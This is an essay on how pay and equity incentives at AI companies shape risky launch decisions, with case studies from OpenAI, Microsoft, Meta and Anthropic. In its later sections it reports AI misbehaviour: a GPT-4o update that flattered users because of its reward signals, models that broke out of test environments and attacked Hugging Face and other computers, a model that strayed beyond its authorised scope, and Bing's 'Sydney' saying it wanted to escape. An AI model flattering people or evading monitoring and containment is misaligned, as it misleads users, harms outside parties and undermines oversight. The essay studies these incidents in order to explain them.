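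In *The Wages of Failure*, Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010) replied to an early version of this argument by looking at a longer period. They added up how much the top five executives at each of the failed investment banks Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers had taken out since 2000, in January 2009 dollars.

| Top five executives together | Bear Stearns | Lehman Brothers |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bonuses, 2000–2008 | $327m | $164m |
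| Net proceeds from selling shares and options, 2000–2008 | $1,106m | $850m |
| Value of holdings at the start of 2000 | about $800m | about $600m |

The Bear Stearns executives gained roughly $600m and the Lehman executives roughly $400m, not counting what they already held in 2000. Shareholders who held on for the whole period lost most of their investment. Each bank's chief executive also lost more than $900m from the 2007 peak value of his shares, but neither bank took back any bonuses from earlier years.

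Bebchuk and colleagues argue that being able to cash in on short-term results gave the executives a reason to accept a greater chance of a large loss later, and that the executives' losses in 2008 do not rule out that this influenced them. They accept that the executives did not foresee the collapse, since the executives would otherwise have sold all their shares. The executives may also have failed to see the risks.

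The two studies are compatible. Bear Stearns and Lehman were not typical, since their chief executives held the two largest stakes in Fahlenbrach and Stulz's sample. Whether taking risks made the executives richer also depends on what they would have earned by running a safer bank, which neither their losses nor the cash they received can show. Measuring losses from the 2007 peak can exaggerate what risk-taking cost them, because the risks that later sank the banks may have contributed to that peak. Counting all the cash exaggerates what they gained from risk-taking, because they would have received bonuses and sold shares at a safer bank too.

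For an AI company, the dispute means that the timing of rewards matters as much as the size of a stake. Both banks made executives wait five years before selling the shares they received as pay, and the executives still took out large sums before the collapse. A company that launches several products a year can pay for many successes before its first serious failure. If a team launches five products, each with the security agent's 10% chance of failure, and the failures are independent, there is a 59% chance that all five succeed. The team would then collect $10m, even though the company's expected loss on the five launches was $300m.

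## Who in an AI company gains from a launch, and who pays if it fails?

In 2025 OpenAI paid its roughly 4,000 employees an average of $1.5m each in stock, according to Wall Street Journal figures based on financial data shown to investors and repeated by Fortune (2026). This stock pay equaled 46% of OpenAI's revenue, compared with an average of about 6% at 18 technology companies, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee*.

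With pay on that scale, almost everyone in the company, including the evaluators who test whether the system is safe, gains when a launch raises the company's value. Groups within the company differ in what else they gain or lose.

| Group | What a success brings, besides a higher share price | What a failure costs, besides a lower one |
|---|---|---|
| Product managers | Bonus, promotion, a larger team | A poor rating, perhaps a cancelled product |
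| Researchers | Credit for the model, better offers from rivals | Delays to their own work while the company tightens its rules |
| Safety evaluators | Little that colleagues can see | Blame for passing the system, new tests to write |
| Security staff | One more system to monitor | Urgent repairs, sometimes to another team's code |
| Executives | Revenue, easier fundraising | Lawsuits, lost trust, possibly their jobs |
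| Directors | Credit for the company's growth | Damaged reputations, lawsuits |

These entries are based mostly on what each group does. Pay records are most complete for executives, because public companies have to disclose executive pay.

### Shares, and when staff can sell them

Anthropic listed on Nasdaq in November 2026 at $83 a share. Holders of its outstanding stock options could buy shares at an average of $2.89, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026). On 30 June the shares covered by those options were worth $98.2bn more than holders would pay for them, and options accounting for about half of that gain could already be exercised. The filing does not show how the gain divides among individuals.

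Both OpenAI and Anthropic let staff turn shares into cash before any listing.

| Sale | Amount | Company valuation | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2024 | $1.5bn | $157bn | |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Several hundred million dollars | $61.5bn | Two years' service; at most 20% of a person's shares and $2m |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | $6.6bn | $500bn | Shares held for two years; at most $30m each |
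| Anthropic, April 2026 | $4.66bn | About $350bn | One year's service |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | About $7bn | $852bn | OpenAI bought the shares with its own money |

Only the amount of the April 2026 sale comes from a company filing. The valuation and service rule for that sale come from unnamed sources who described the plan two months earlier in The Business Times' *Anthropic kicks off share sale for staffers of up to US$6 billion*. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* took the terms of the 2025 buyback from The Information, and its *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires* took those of the October 2025 sale from the Wall Street Journal. According to *OpenAI-Aktie* (Walter, 2026), Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources for the August 2026 sale, which CNBC then confirmed.

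About 75 people each sold the maximum of $30m in OpenAI shares in October 2025. If a model they worked on fails badly in 2027, they will lose money on any shares they still own, but they will keep the $30m unless OpenAI has a right to reclaim it.

However, OpenAI staff sold only $6.6bn of the $10.3bn of shares the company had planned for, and they reportedly read the lower total as a sign of confidence, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reportedly closes new $6.6B secondary sale at $500B valuation* (2025). If that reading is right, many staff resemble the bank chief executives who kept their shares into the 2008 crisis. Those who sell early can also miss later gains. Anthropic shareholders who sold at $25.91 in April 2026 received less than a third of what the same shares fetched in November.

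Anthropic's listing limits how fast staff can sell their shares. Eligible employees could sell 10% on the first day, and can sell another 35% after the company publishes its 2026 results. After that, most must use a trading plan that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance, with a 60-day wait for many of them, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. An evaluator who finds a serious fault in a model therefore can't quickly sell shares before outsiders hear of it, unless a sale is already due.

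The plans should also let executives discuss sensitive information with staff more openly, which could help warnings about a launch reach the people who decide on it. But even for the co-founders and the largest shareholders, the restrictions last at most 365 days after the listing, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). They would no longer apply if a failure took two years to appear.

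### What shares do to an evaluator's judgment

Suppose a safety evaluator at OpenAI owns $5m of shares when the company is worth $852bn, and is assessing the hypothetical security agent. If the share price exactly reflects the company's gains and losses, the evaluator's shares gain about $590 if the launch succeeds and lose about $8,800 if it fails. With a 10% chance of failure, the evaluator's expected loss from a launch is about $350.

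Owning shares gives people only a weak incentive to make the decision that is right for the company. A product manager with the same holding also expects to lose $350 on the shares if the launch goes ahead, but expects to gain about $65,000 from bonuses and promotion as one of the twenty people on the team, after allowing for the personal cost of a failure. If all twenty held $5m each, they would together own about 0.01% of the company, far below the 2.2% at which the team would break even on the launch.

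Shares have a much larger influence on launches that could change the value of the whole company. If a flagship model would raise OpenAI's value by 10%, an evaluator with $5 million in shares would gain $500,000 from its release, which is a good reason to worry about paying evaluators in stock. A test result that delays the model past a share sale or a listing would also cost the evaluator money directly, even if the delay did the company no lasting harm.

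An evaluator paid only a salary, with no equity, would have no such stake, but would also have less reason to care if needless caution damaged the company. Equity does the most harm when the company gains from a launch by exposing outsiders to a risk of harm it won't have to pay for. The evaluator then shares the company's financial interest, which conflicts with the public's.

Employees' losses on equity are also limited. If their shares become worthless, they don't have to pay the company's remaining debts. Options reach this limit sooner, because exercising them gains nothing once the share price falls to the exercise price. Limited losses can encourage gambling, but most of Anthropic's option holders are far from that limit. The share price would have to fall by more than 96% from $83 to reach their average exercise price, so an ordinary failed launch costs them almost as much as it would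 cost someone with ordinary shares. Recent hires, whose exercise prices are closer to the market price, have more protection.

Shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares, and this limit matters most in a catastrophe. Anthropic's listing document warned that the damages from a catastrophic AI incident could be too large to insure, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. At $83 a share, the company's outstanding shares were worth about $1.1tn. If an incident caused $3tn of harm, people other than shareholders would bear at least $1.9tn of it, however much stock the staff held.

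### Bonuses, targets and promotion

*Com foco em resultados, Meta aposta em bônus de até 300%* (Exame, 2026) describes an internal Meta memo obtained by Business Insider. Under the 2026 bonus scheme in the memo, each employee gets a percentage of a base bonus. Employees who fall short of expectations get nothing, those who need to improve get 50%, those rated "excellent" get 115%, and those with extraordinary impact get 200%. A small group can get 300%.

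Each step up is worth more than the one below it, so the schedule is convex in the ratings. An employee who is sure of 115% would do better on average with an even chance of 50% or 200%:

0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 200% = 125%

Meta's bonus table favours an ambitious launch over a safe one if ratings follow results. Meta also rates people and pays bonuses twice a year, so employees can receive a bonus for a launch months before a slow failure becomes visible. Managers could counter both effects by giving poor ratings for reckless launches that happened to succeed. A poor rating can also damage a career beyond the lost bonus, which makes a risky launch less attractive.

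Usage targets give employees a personal reason to want more AI systems inside the company, whether or not the systems help. In 2025 Meta told employees that "AI-driven impact" would count in their reviews. Some then prompted AI tools more often to raise their token counts (a token is a small chunk of text that a model processes), according to Digital Trends' *Meta is changing how it judges employees after an unusual AI experiment*. One employee built a leaderboard with titles such as "Token Legend". Like the contractor in Holmstrom and Milgrom's example who gets a bonus for punctuality, these employees put their effort into what their employer measured.

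In September 2026 Meta told engineers that it would not judge them by token counts or dashboards of AI use. Cornelißen (2026) recounts in *Meta streicht den Tokenzähler aus der Bewertung* that The Information reported the memo and WIRED confirmed it with three employees. A Meta spokesperson told WIRED that the company had always judged people on their contributions. Under the new guidance, managers are to consider the quality of output, the speed of work, and the complexity and scope of problems, according to 龙 in *Meta宣布调整AI绩效考核标准，“刷Token”行为被明确否定*. Speed is probably the easiest of these to observe, and careful testing slows work down.

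Salesforce, which sells AI agents to businesses, ties some executive pay to how much customers use them. Half of the funding for one of its stock option awards depends on how many tasks the agents carry out for customers, and the other half on recurring revenue from two products, according to Corporate Board Member's *The AI Compensation Challenge*. Rewarding executives for the number of tasks directly rewards wide deployment. But a pay consultant quoted in the article calls this one of the only disclosed examples of such a target in a long-term plan. In annual bonuses, strategic and individual goals typically count for 20% to 30%, and AI goals are only part of that. Explicit launch targets therefore seem to have a modest effect on executives' pay, although a product team's targets may be stricter and less public.

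OpenAI changed its rules on vesting, the process by which employees earn a firm right to their shares, to encourage risk-taking. New employees used to wait 12 months for their first shares. OpenAI cut the wait to six months in April 2025 and told staff in December that it would end the wait entirely, according to unnamed people cited in Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). Fortune (2025) quotes the Wall Street Journal as saying the change was meant to let new staff take risks "without fear of being let go before accessing their first chunk of equity". xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had made a similar change in summer 2025.

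OpenAI probably made the change with ambitious projects in mind, not dangerous launches. It protects a new product manager whose launch fails as much as a new evaluator whose objection annoys the product manager. Whether it leads to more risky launches depends on which of them was holding back for fear of losing their shares.

A researcher's largest reward may come from another employer. Meta reportedly offered one researcher from Apple more than $200m, according to Entrepreneur's *Here's Why Anthropic Refuses to Offer 9-Figure Pay Like Meta*. Anthropic refused to match such offers and pays staff by level, without negotiation. Fixed levels make it harder to reward someone privately for a single launch, but a rival still can. A researcher known for a successful model can leave before its faults appear, like the trader in Acharya and colleagues' example.

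Safety staff have fewer visible results to show for good work. Someone who writes as an OpenAI employee, commenting on the essay *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, says that people get promotions and resources for work that is obviously useful to the company, and that safety research does much better if it also improves the model's abilities or prevents an embarrassing failure in a product already in use. This is one person's unverified account of one company. If it is accurate, evaluators get credit for catching some failures, and the reviewer in the earlier example, who got none, was an extreme case. Work on harms that have never happened would earn the least credit.

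### Executives and directors

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, received $17.96m in 2025, about three-quarters of it in stock and options. Anthropic says it pays executives mostly in equity to align them with long-term shareholder value, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO's $18 Million Pay Was Mostly Stock And Options* (2026).

Some of that equity also depended on the listing. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reported that Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, each held 1,717,000 stock units that could vest only once the registration for the listing took effect. At $83 a unit, each block was worth about $143m. They had a reason for caution, because a scandal that stopped the listing could have cost them all of it, but also a reason to launch, because weak growth might have stopped the listing too. A safety problem can stop a listing, or at least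 postpone it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a listing in 2026 as "ill-advised" amid concerns about AI safety, according to NPR's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records* (2026).

Anthropic's seven founders sold more than 23 million shares in the offering, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). That comes to about $1.9bn at the offer price. They still own roughly 10% of the company, worth about $150bn, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), so they have sold only a little over 1% of their stake. But they have promised to give 80% of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei made US$18 million in 2025* (2026). If they keep that promise, they will personally bear only a fifth of the loss from a fall in the share price,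 and the causes they want to support will bear the rest.

Leaders of the same company can have different financial stakes. In February 2026 Fortune reported that Altman had no equity in OpenAI and a salary of $76,000. Greg Brockman, its president, has said in court that his shares are worth roughly $30bn. A successful launch could make Brockman billions of dollars richer while bringing Altman mainly influence and standing. Altman's lack of shares removes one reason to favour a risky launch, but it also means he wouldn't lose money directly if the company's value collapsed.

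SpaceX, which now owns xAI, has promised Musk extra shares if its market value reaches $7.5tn and it puts a million people on Mars. It was worth about $1.77tn when it listed in June 2026. The award pays nothing if the company only doubles in value, so it rewards large bets, although Musk's existing shares give him a great deal to lose. For AI staff who hold SpaceX stock, its value depends on the rocket business as well as the models. AI staff at Google hold shares in a company with a very large advertising business, so a typical AI launch will probably affect their wealth less than a launch at OpenAI or Anthropic affects the wealth of staff there.

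Directors have much less at stake. From 2027 Anthropic will pay each outside director $100,000 a year in cash and $325,000 in stock, according to Financial Express. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. Its trustees receive only a fixed fee, so unlike the directors they don't gain from a rising share price. The founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters and can overrule the trust if employees side with them, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Employees get special votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity, which gives more say to staff who have promised away part of their gain.

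### Can responsible people make an irresponsible company?

*Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* argues that a company may take risks that nearly all its staff would reject. In its deliberately simple example, a company must choose between a 10% chance of destroying the world and losing a fifth of its market share for certain. A company that cares only about money takes the gamble, because it considers the end of the world no worse than bankruptcy. The essay then describes ways this could happen without anyone malicious in charge.

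Hiring is one way a company can end up with staff who underestimate a risk. Suppose candidates' estimates of the security agent's chance of failure range from 2% to 20%. If the company hires only people who put it below 6.25%, the company's own limit, all its staff will sincerely believe the launch is worthwhile, even though the true figure is 10%. This can happen without anyone planning it, because people who think the company reckless may not apply.

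It is also difficult for an employee to refuse alone. Someone who won't work on a launch may lose the job and any unvested shares, and a replacement will do the work anyway. Each employee may therefore comply even if all would prefer to stop. According to the essay, refusal still has some effect, because it causes delay and the replacement is likely to be less skilled.

Companies could also keep teams apart, so that no one has all the facts needed to see the danger. The commenter who writes as an OpenAI employee doubts that this matters much. The commenter says that teams in large companies fail to talk to one another anyway, and that getting them to talk often doesn't change what they do. But the commenter calls selective hiring "very real", because many people who worry about human extinction refuse to join OpenAI and others leave because of stress. The commenter also guesses that many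 senior staff no longer work for financial gain, and that very capable people who care mainly about money quit after a few years. If so, bonuses and shares would influence senior researchers less than one would expect from the amounts, and the beliefs they arrived with would matter more.

Self-selection among staff can also be used to defend these companies. Skilled AI researchers can choose among several employers, so those who join a company presumably accept the risks it takes. A group of researchers founded Anthropic after leaving OpenAI over its approach to safety. On this view, a risky launch may reflect what the staff honestly think is right, and the company hasn't overridden anyone.

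That is a fair answer to the charge that companies coerce or bribe their employees. But agreement among people who joined because they were optimistic is poor evidence that the risk is low, and customers and the public didn't choose to join. Another commenter worries that people at so many AI companies think their own employer would use its influence better than the rival that would replace it, since they can't all be right. To measure the effect of selection, a company could ask people who turn down its job offers to estimate the risk of its next launch, and compare their answers with those of the people it hired.

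## What do documented launch decisions show?

The pay and hiring practices of AI companies give some staff reasons to favour risky launches. Outsiders who want to know whether a launch was ever decided for those reasons have to rely on leaks, court testimony and the companies' own explanations of what went wrong.

### Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, Microsoft tested it on Bing search users in India. The two companies had set up a joint safety board to review AI systems before release. According to the Indian news outlet Madhyamam, which retells a New Yorker investigation, Microsoft bypassed this board and ran the test against OpenAI's advice.

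Tasha McCauley, then a member of OpenAI's board, heard about the tests in India informally after a board meeting at which Sam Altman had not mentioned them. Jacob Hilton, a researcher who has since left OpenAI, said the incident was "kind of completely ignored". Microsoft spokesperson Frank Shaw told the New York Times that the tests had not used GPT-4, but the company later confirmed that they had.

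Microsoft could have learned about its chatbot's problems from trials in India. In February 2023, when a limited set of users had access to the new Bing, the chatbot told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine and that it was in love with him. Fortune (2023) reported that users in India had apparently run into the chatbot's problems months earlier. Yet the head of a team working on the chatbot wrote on Twitter that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type", according to Semafor. He later acknowledged that his team had apparently missed some cases. Microsoft told Semafor that it had been testing a chat feature based on earlier models in India since late 2020, so the complaints may not have concerned GPT-4.

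Under the three tests in the opening section, a launch shows misalignment inside a company only if its supporters bear less of the loss than the company does, its possible outcomes vary widely, and the company would have refused it with the same information. Microsoft stood to gain search users, and OpenAI would have shared the blame if its model had misbehaved. A trial in one country limits the damage from an ordinary fault, but nobody could say how bad the worst fault might be until the safety board had reviewed the model. However, nothing in these accounts suggests that Microsoft's leadership would have refused the trial. If it wanted the trial, no team acted against its employer, and the conflict was between two companies, one of which could ignore their shared review body. OpenAI's directors, including McCauley, might have objected, but they hadn't heard about the trial.

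Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified under oath that Altman once told her, incorrectly, that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*). When asked whether she believed Altman was telling the truth, she answered "no".

If Murati is right, a senior executive received false information about whether a model needed a review. That is closer to internal misalignment than anything reported about the Indian test, although the safety board might have approved the model anyway. Murati's testimony carries more weight than an anonymous quotation because she risked a perjury charge if she lied. But she now runs a competitor, Thinking Machines Lab, and testified in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, who owns another. Musk's lawyers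 used testimony from Murati and other former OpenAI figures to attack Altman's credibility, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

### One week to test GPT-4o

In 2023 OpenAI promised the White House that it would test new models rigorously for safety. Its first big chance to apply its new Preparedness Framework came with GPT-4o, which its leaders had decided to launch in May 2024. Some members of the safety team felt pressured to rush the tests to meet that date, according to three anonymous people quoted in a Washington Post report that the Sun Journal republished. "We basically failed at the process," one of them said. OpenAI invited employees to a launch party before the testing had begun.

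The testers completed the evaluations in one week, despite complaints from employees that OpenAI was treating its new safety procedure as an afterthought. Those employees had no worrying test result and expected the model to pass.

A representative of the preparedness team, which ran the tests, told the Post that a week had been enough but that the timing had been "squeezed". He had expected the tight schedule, and in April he agreed with Murati and other leaders that OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o, which the team had already tested, if the evaluations turned up anything alarming. The team also held rehearsals and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It warned the Safety Advisory Group that the group would have little time to analyse the results.

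OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful for its teams. She added that OpenAI had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work and would allow more time in future.

The fallback plan gave the product team less reason to resent the tests. If a tested version is ready to replace the new one, the product team loses only what the new version would have added when a test goes badly, and testers face less pressure to pass the model. But a fallback helps only if the tests are good enough to find faults.

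Rushing a test can turn a launch the company should accept into one it should refuse, even if the system passes. Suppose the invented security agent's 10% chance of failure comes from a hidden fault, and a full test would find the fault in 80% of the agents that have it. Out of 100 such agents, 10 would have the fault. The full test would catch 8 of those, and the other 92 agents would pass, including 2 with the fault. An agent that passed would therefore have a 2.2% chance of failure, well below the company's limit of 6.25%. If a rushed test found the fault only 30% of the time, 97 agents would pass, including 7 with the fault. An agent that passed would then have a 7.2% chance of failure, so the company should refuse to launch it. The product team would accept a 28.6% chance of failure, so it has no reason to prefer the slower test.

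None of the people quoted by the Post claims that a longer test would have changed the decision on GPT-4o, so the case does not meet the condition that the company would have refused the launch. OpenAI's leaders set the date themselves and knew that time was short. William Saunders, a research engineer who had left OpenAI in February 2024, said he had noticed a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates, which suggests that GPT-4o wasn't an isolated case. But if leaders repeatedly and knowingly chose speed, the problem was the company's own priorities.

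Hilton called the Preparedness Framework "well-drafted and thorough" in a statement reproduced in thezvi's *OpenAI #8*. But he warned that the teams applying it might have little recourse if the company didn't give them enough time to do the work properly.

### An update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how this happened.

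The problem began in training, where OpenAI scores a model's answers using several reward signals and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new signal probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

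OpenAI then put the updated model through its usual checks.

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality | Generally good |
| Expert testers | How the model behaves in conversation | Some said it felt slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users | No specific test for sycophancy |
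| A/B tests | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI describes only the safety evaluations as able to block a launch. It also tested models for hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact) and deception, but used those results mainly to track progress. OpenAI researchers were already studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on ChatGPT, but that work was not yet part of the launch process.

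Nobody on the testing team explicitly warned about sycophancy, though some of the expert testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of their impressions, even though the evaluations and user trials looked good. It launched the update because users in the trial had responded well.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night, to reduce the harm, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

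OpenAI first explained in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In a fuller account a few days later, it said the launch had been the wrong decision and changed its rules so that hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems would count as reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches on the basis of testers' impressions or indirect measurements, even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to let some volunteers try new models before release, and to announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

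The software developer Simon Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the testers. This resembles Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, in which a contractor paid to finish on time neglects detail. OpenAI could count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and compare usage, but it couldn't quantify a tester's sense that something was wrong. The same imbalance had already affected the model in training, where a new reward for pleasing users weakened the signal that had discouraged flattery.

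User trials can also miss a harm that is serious but rare. Suppose the update would badly affect one user in 10,000, perhaps by encouraging someone in a mental health crisis to stop treatment. A trial with 10,000 people would include about one such user, whose rating would barely change the average and might even be a thumbs-up. Among the 500 million weekly users OpenAI reported for ChatGPT, 50,000 would be affected.

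The April update is weak evidence of misaligned incentives. Users bore much of the harm, but OpenAI doesn't say which team wanted the launch or what its members stood to gain. OpenAI expected the update to be "fairly subtle", so the people who approved it probably did not think they were taking a large risk. They also knew about the testers' doubts. OpenAI's later regret does not show that it would have refused the update with the information it had at the time.

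The decision-makers may have given the user trial too much weight because higher usage was good for them, or they may have made an honest mistake about which evidence to trust. OpenAI's new rule helps in both cases because it gives the testers' judgment formal weight.

### Warnings before the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of their testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, an AI start-up, without being instructed to. Months earlier, two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, who saw the emails, reported this in the New York Times in September 2026 (*OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security*).

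According to the full article, which DT Next republished, executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures in response. Two employees also said colleagues had raised similar concerns for months and had asked about weaknesses in the software the company used to manage day-to-day safety. They said OpenAI dismissed the questions or acted too slowly each time.

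Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, replied that the company took all security reports seriously and had internal channels for raising them. He acknowledged "a need to move faster" on security and said OpenAI had slowed some AI development and was strengthening security in research and testing. In September, after another model got past new safeguards and reached the internet, OpenAI announced that it was pausing training for its most advanced models.

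This account fits the incentive model better than the April update does. Extra monitoring would have delayed the people working towards the launch date, while much of the damage from an escape would fall on companies like Hugging Face that had no part in the decision. The possible outcomes of skipping the monitoring also ranged widely, from saving a few days on an ordinary test to an escaped model attacking any organisation it could reach.

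But the emails reached top executives, so the problem was not that a product team had hidden a danger from its superiors. Employees told the Times that Greg Brockman, the president, and Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day decisions about security, and that Altman was not closely involved. The article does not identify who answered the emails. If it was Brockman, he had far more to lose than most employees from a scandal that damaged the company, because his shares are worth billions. He might have underestimated the danger, or judged the risk worth taking because much of the harm would fall on outsiders.

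OpenAI's later decision to pause training shows that it valued security more after it saw the damage, but not what a fully informed decision-maker would have done months earlier, when an escape was only a possibility. The Times account also does not establish that the monitoring the employees wanted would have stopped the attack.

Outside researchers had similar experiences with OpenAI, even when their warnings would not have delayed a launch. In July researchers at the security company Hacktron told OpenAI they had found a way into its systems that could have let them read employees' Slack messages. Stuckey wrote to them that it was "pretty sad" they had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. In September the Objective-See Foundation, a non-profit that studies security, reported a flaw that could expose a user's entire ChatGPT history on a compromised device.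 The report languished until one of the foundation's analysts contacted Stuckey and friends at the company directly. OpenAI then fixed the flaw and paid the foundation $500.

OpenAI was slow to respond to the outside researchers even though their warnings didn't delay any launch, so pressure to launch is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The slow response suggests that security was a low priority across the company, or that the security staff had too much to do. Changing the product team's bonuses would not have gotten Hacktron a faster response, but a larger security staff might have, as might a rule that someone must answer every serious warning within a few days.

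### Launches that companies held back

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised security concerns. It had planned a public release in October, but in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

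A few months earlier, OpenAI had apparently put its schedule ahead of employees' warnings. Since then, the attack on Hugging Face had given a real example of the danger, and another accident would have harmed OpenAI far more than the first because the public and the government were now watching. The researchers who objected to GPT-6.1 Astra also had test results, while the two employees who had emailed executives were worried about what might happen if nobody was watching the tests. Two decisions are too few to tell which of these differences mattered most.

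If the harm another accident would do to the company explains the change, companies may hold back mainly after a public failure, and their caution could fade as attention moves elsewhere. If the test results explain it, better testing would help even at a company that had never had an accident. A company that held back a dangerous model because of test results alone, before any accident, would be evidence for the second, more hopeful explanation.

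In September 2026 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that his company had also delayed a launch, holding up a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He mentioned the delay while implying that the AI industry did not need to slow down, so it supported his case that companies can restrain themselves. His statement may still be true, but a brief public remark is much weaker evidence than OpenAI's account of the April update, which describes the tests, the doubts and the decision.

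*Microsoft tests Grok 4 in restricted Azure preview* (Çıtak, 2025) relays a report by The Verge that Microsoft had planned to offer Grok 4, a model made by Musk's xAI, through its cloud service, Azure. Microsoft's red team, the specialists who attack a system to find its weaknesses, then reported "ugly" findings. In August 2025, Microsoft restricted the model to a private preview for selected customers instead of launching it fully.

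Earlier that year, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had hurried the DeepSeek R1 model onto the same service, so the company was not cautious about every model. Its incentives with Grok 4 may have made caution easier. Microsoft sells access to models from many developers and would probably lose little revenue by limiting one of them, while a model that gave offensive or dangerous answers could upset the business customers who buy its other services. xAI needed the launch to reach those customers. Microsoft had less to gain from the launch and made the decision, which is roughly the arrangement someone would want for restraining an over-eager product team.

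A private preview also gave Microsoft an option between approval and refusal. If a harmful answer reaches a few selected customers, the company can withdraw the model with little damage, and it learns something about how the model behaves in use. Microsoft also limited its test of GPT-4 in India, but started it before the joint safety board had approved the model. Small trials are most useful when the people running them look for complaints and take them seriously.

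OpenAI withdrew its April 2025 ChatGPT update within days, which probably prevented further harm. But a company can only withdraw a model that it still controls, and withdrawal can't undo the damage if the model has already attacked another organisation's computers. The option to withdraw therefore justifies more risk in an ordinary product update than in a test of a model that can break into computers.

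### What the public record leaves out

People usually leak to journalists because they think something went wrong. When a product manager delays a launch after a colleague raises a concern, nobody has a reason to leak the story. Leaked accounts therefore make warnings look less effective than they are.

Suppose employees object to 20 of a company's proposed launches. Executives hold back 10 of those and go ahead with the other 10, one of which fails. If journalists hear only about the failure, the public will know only that executives ignored a warning and the launch failed. It won't know that executives accepted half of the objections, or that the other nine launches they approved over objections went well. Judging the executives fairly would also require knowing how many of the 10 launches they held back would have failed, which nobody can observe directly.

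At least some objections work without becoming public. Amanda Askell, who works at Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that colleagues had invited her into launch discussions to hear her ethical concerns, knowing she might delay or stop the launch. She said they did this because they didn't want to launch if there was a serious concern and trusted her to be reasonable. She was replying to Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who had warned that product staff would stop inviting safety staff who might "scuttle" a launch or criticise it publicly afterwards. thezvi quotes both. Each may be describing their own company accurately. Achiam's warning also suggests another gap in the record, since people who aren't invited to a meeting can't report what was decided there.

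Most of the detailed accounts also concern OpenAI. Of the 13 people who signed a June 2024 open letter asking AI companies to protect staff who warn about risks, 11 were current or former OpenAI employees. OpenAI may take more risks than its competitors, but outsiders also know more about it because it makes the best-known chatbot and because Musk's lawsuit forced its former executives to testify. The New York Times, which reported the employees' emails, is suing OpenAI over copyright, as it disclosed in the article. Its reporters saw the emails, but its copyright suit is a reason to look for independent confirmation.

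OpenAI also published a long account of its failed update, which a more secretive company might not have done. If readers treat every published mistake as proof that a company is unusually reckless, companies will have less reason to explain their mistakes. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and critic of the company, called the recent AI attacks "in some sense" a problem specific to OpenAI, but added that other companies were not much better. Google, Meta and Anthropic have all disclosed that their models escaped testing environments and attacked other computers, but it is not clear from those disclosures whether anyone at the companies had objected beforehand.

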